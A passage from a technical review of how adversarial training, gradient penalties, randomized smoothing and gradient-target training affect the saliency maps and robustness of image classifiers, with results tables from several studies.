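The amount of computation depends on the number of attack steps, so a smaller budget doesn't reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of nine times the usual computation is for a ten-step attack, whereas a one-step attack takes roughly twice the usual amount. One-step training can fail to protect a model against PGD when the budget is large, but this matters less to someone who wants clear maps rather than a defence. Aggarwal and colleagues got similar localisation results with one-step and PGD training, and Gong, Dou and Farnia used a single step in their main experiments. But in Yang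 and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment, one-step training reduced feature leakage by only 9%, compared with 37% for PGD.

### Penalising the gradient directly

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained without attacks and penalised the loss gradient itself:

min over θ of Σ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂² ]

The sum runs over the training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Etmann and colleagues later used this method, called double backpropagation. It resembles l2 adversarial training with a small budget, which adds ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ to the loss, but squaring gives large gradients more weight. A gradient of length 2 adds 16 times as much to the loss as one of length 0.5, compared with 4 times in adversarial training. Like other l2 penalties, the squared penalty shouldn't make maps sparse.

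The method was tested on three sets of small images of digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted one-step attacks computed on other networks but remained vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves. The adversarial training in the comparison used only one-step attacks, so the results don't show how the penalty compares with PGD training.

Under stronger targeted attacks, accuracy became misleading because the attacked digits often looked like the target digit. If a 0 has been altered to look like a 6, classifying it as a 6 isn't really a mistake. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore ran a pilot study with 11 people, who rated the penalised networks' misclassifications as more legitimate than those of other networks. This result supports using attacked images as counterfactual explanations, but the study didn't test whether people understand the gradient maps.

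Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, compared two penalties against PGD training on Imagenette. The first, Jacobian regularisation, penalises the gradients of all the logits. The second penalises every neuron's response to random noise. For each image, they drew five random perturbations with an l2 length of 20 and measured the average absolute change in each layer's activations. The second penalty is the sum of these averages over the layers, divided by 20.

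The table gives results for Integrated Gradients. The faithfulness score is high when removing the pixels with the largest attributions lowers the model's output the most.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Under AutoAttack | Faithfulness | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10 | Standard | 97% | 0% | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| PreResNet10 | PGD | 79% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.64 |
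| PreResNet10 | Jacobian penalty | 90% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| PreResNet10 | Neuron penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| VGG19 | Standard | 96% | 2% | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| VGG19 | PGD | 94% | 42% | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| VGG19 | Jacobian penalty | 93% | 15% | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| VGG19 | Neuron penalty | 93% | 13% | −0.08 | 0.74 |

For PreResNet10, the neuron penalty matched PGD training on faithfulness and reduced accuracy much less. For VGG19, every faithfulness score was negative, so no method gave good maps by this measure. The PGD-trained VGG19 was by far the most robust but had the lowest faithfulness score, which is further evidence that robustness alone doesn't determine the quality of a map.

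### Random noise, and averaging after training

Randomized smoothing replaces a network f with its average over noisy copies of the input, f̂(x) = E[f(x + u)], where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Unlike PGD training, it comes with a guarantee. If the averaged probabilities of the top two classes are p₁ and p₂, no perturbation with an l2 length below

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

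Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. To generate pictures of a class, they followed the gradient of the class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Using more copies made little difference. At a noise level of σ = 1, this method tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made no large visible difference.

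All of this concerns generated pictures, not saliency maps. In Han and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, a radiologist rated gradient maps from noise-trained networks well below those from an adversarially trained one. Training with noise may therefore be a weaker substitute for saliency maps.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies is also what SmoothGrad does to a standard model after training. The two procedures are closely related, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

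∇E[z(x + u)] = E[∇z(x + u)]

where z is the logit of the class. With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the standard model. But the model that makes the decisions is the unsmoothed one, which may behave differently. In randomized smoothing, the smoothed model makes the decisions, so the map and the model match. The price is that every prediction needs many passes through the network.

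SmoothGrad doesn't reduce accuracy or require retraining, so it is the natural choice for a standard model already in use. Its main risk, as Ross and Doshi-Velez pointed out, is that smoothing away gradients in the background may hide the model's sensitivity there. Attackers use the raw gradient, so they can still exploit that sensitivity.

Gong, Dou and Farnia compared adversarial training with smoothing after training by attacking the maps each produces. Small attacks changed a standard model's maps a lot, even with SmoothGrad, while the plain gradients of adversarially trained networks were much more stable. The researchers also trained each kind of network twice, with different random seeds and a tenth of the training images replaced. Adversarial training made the maps from the two runs agree more closely than smoothing did.

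### Choosing the structure of the map

Gong, Dou and Farnia also generalised the fixed budget. In their method, the attacker can use any perturbation δ but pays a price h(δ) for it:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − h(δ) ]

To first order, the attacker's net gain is h*(g) = max over δ of [g · δ − h(δ)], where g is the loss gradient. The function h* is called the Fenchel conjugate of h, and training penalises it. A price of zero within the budget and infinity outside it gives back ordinary adversarial training and its dual-norm penalty. Other prices encourage other structures:

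- **Elastic net.** Each pixel can change by ε₁ for free, and a larger change costs (|δᵢ| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂). The resulting penalty is ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂², which encourages sparse maps that are also stable.
- **Group norm.** The budget limits the l2 length of the change within each patch of pixels. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the gradient's lengths over the patches, so whole patches tend to drop out together and the remaining areas are more connected.
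- **Harmonisation.** Changes are cheaper where a reference map, such as a record of human gaze, marks the pixels as unimportant. Training then suppresses the gradient there.

For the elastic net, suppose ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 and a pixel's gradient is 1. The best attack changes the pixel by 0.03, which raises the loss by 0.03. Subtracting 0.01 for the size of the change leaves a net gain of 0.02, which equals the elastic net penalty, 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1².

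The maps were tested on artificial images for which the correct map is known. Each image has a background, an area that shows only where the object is, and a smaller area with the features that distinguish the classes. A good map should pick out the distinguishing features.

| Training | Share of the distinguishing area found | Share of highlighted pixels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.47% | 16.22% |
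| l1 penalty (l-infinity budget) | 65.06% | 30.84% |
| Group norm | 63.78% | 29.77% |
| Elastic net | 65.65% | 31.29% |
| Harmonisation | 67.05% | 28.15% |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the share of highlighted pixels that were correct, though more than two thirds were still wrong. The choice among the first three penalties made little difference. When the scoring also required maps to separate the object's location from the background, the maps from those three covered less of the relevant area than those from standard training, because they were sparser and left out much of the object.

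On bird photographs, harmonisation raised the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency and gaze maps from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted l2 penalty did not clearly change this overlap. Part of harmonisation's gain is to be expected, though, because the training used gaze maps.

Adding a gradient penalty directly to standard training didn't produce structured maps in their examples, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found training with a gradient penalty almost equivalent to adversarial training, but in smaller networks and with very small perturbations.

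### Guiding the map during adversarial training

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind *Robust Attribution Regularization*) combines PGD training with two penalties on Grad-CAM maps. One penalises changes in the map under attack, and the other penalises differences between the map and a guide. A further term trains the network on blends of images from the same class.

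The guide is a greyscale copy of the image, which avoids hand-labelling. It therefore marks bright areas as important even if they are background, so a dark animal against snow gets the wrong guidance. When a network trained on one dataset had to classify images from others, replacing the greyscale guides with human-labelled ones raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on one of them and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another.

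Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02, the method was more accurate than seven other methods on all eight datasets. None of those seven is ordinary PGD training, so the new method without its guide is a better comparison. The explanations were scored on comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the class probability when the highlighted area is removed, and sufficiency, which is the fall when only that area remains. Adding the guide improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight datasets and sufficiency on only two, and it lowered accuracy under attack on five. The guide's benefit is therefore unclear.

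Chen and colleagues report a gain of 37 points under attack for 16% more training time. The 16% is probably relative to one of the best competing methods, because the gain matches their method's average lead over those competitors on four of the datasets. It can hardly be relative to standard training, because ten PGD steps per update would add much more time.

### Does training for recognisable gradients make a model robust?

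Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse direction by training networks on unmodified images with a target for each gradient:

L(θ, x, y) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇z(t), g(x, t))]

Here z(t) is the logit of class t, g(x, t) is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between its two arguments. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it doesn't directly make the gradient smaller.

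The simplest targets point from the image towards the average image of the class. Better targets come from a diffusion model, which estimates ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x), the direction that makes class t more likely. The table compares networks trained with diffusion targets against standard and adversarially trained ones. Each cell gives three accuracies, measured on unmodified images, under l2 AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5, and under l-infinity AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 (4/255 for STL).

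| Dataset and network | Standard | Gradient targets | Adversarial, l2 | Adversarial, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% / 0% / 0% | 78.6% / 55.4% / 24.0% | 86.8% / 60.8% / 19.6% | 82.5% / 56.6% / 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5% / 0.9% / 0% | 85.8% / 61.0% / 22.1% | 72.8% / 43.0% / 8.1% | 62.2% / 42.8% / 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 0% / 0% | 55.9% / 29.3% / 8.2% | 58.1% / 30.5% / 8.0% | 52.9% / 26.3% / 14.6% |
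| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6% / 0% / 0% | 74.8% / 66.0% / 43.5% | 55.0% / 46.0% / 23.3% | 54.9% / 46.3% / 28.3% |

Gradient targets made every network much more robust, and on STL they worked far better than adversarial training. AutoAttack is a strong test because one of its four attacks doesn't use gradients, so a network can't pass just by having misleading gradients. The diffusion model isn't essential. With average images as targets, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 still reached 47.3% accuracy under the l2 attack, though only 11.2% under the l-infinity attack.

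In the earlier example of two normal distributions, changing only the direction of a linear classifier's gradient both aligns it with the visible difference between the classes and makes the classifier more robust. The most accurate linear classifier has gradient (1, 20), and its boundary lies only 0.25 from each class mean. Turning the gradient to (1, 0.2), the visible difference between the classes, moves the boundary to 1.02 from each mean. Accuracy falls from about 99% to 85% because the classifier now makes little use of the precise second feature.

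Noack and colleagues trained new networks to match saliency maps from an adversarially trained network. They first smoothed the maps with SmoothGrad and removed small values, and during training they also penalized the length of the gradient. They also ran controls with shuffled pixels and with maps from a standard network. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under 40-step l-infinity PGD.

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Under PGD, 4/255 | Under PGD, 8/255 |
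|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled maps as targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Standard network's maps as targets | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust network's maps as targets | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget of 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

At 4/255, shuffled targets produced more than half of the improvement, presumably because the extra penalty made the gradients smaller. The remaining 17 points or so came from the content of the robust network's maps. Smoothed maps from a standard network were no better than shuffled ones, though Noack and colleagues had tuned the penalties for the robust network's maps.

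They argue that interpretability itself contributes to robustness, because smoothed targets generally worked better than raw gradients. But the targets came from a robust network, so the new networks may have learned that network's features from them. PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep their predictions when random values replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2 rose from 16.4% to 49.1%. They acknowledge that an earlier study found no such benefit. They tested only gradient-based attacks, and training on partly randomised images might improve robustness regardless of its effect on the maps.

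Recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness. Noack and colleagues' loss constrains only the gradient of the correct class's logit, so a network could match the target by adding the same function to every logit, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's example, without changing its predictions. More robustness doesn't always bring better alignment either, as the decline in Srinivas and colleagues' third regime shows. The most likely explanation is that both properties usually come from the network relying less on faint patterns and more on features that people can see.
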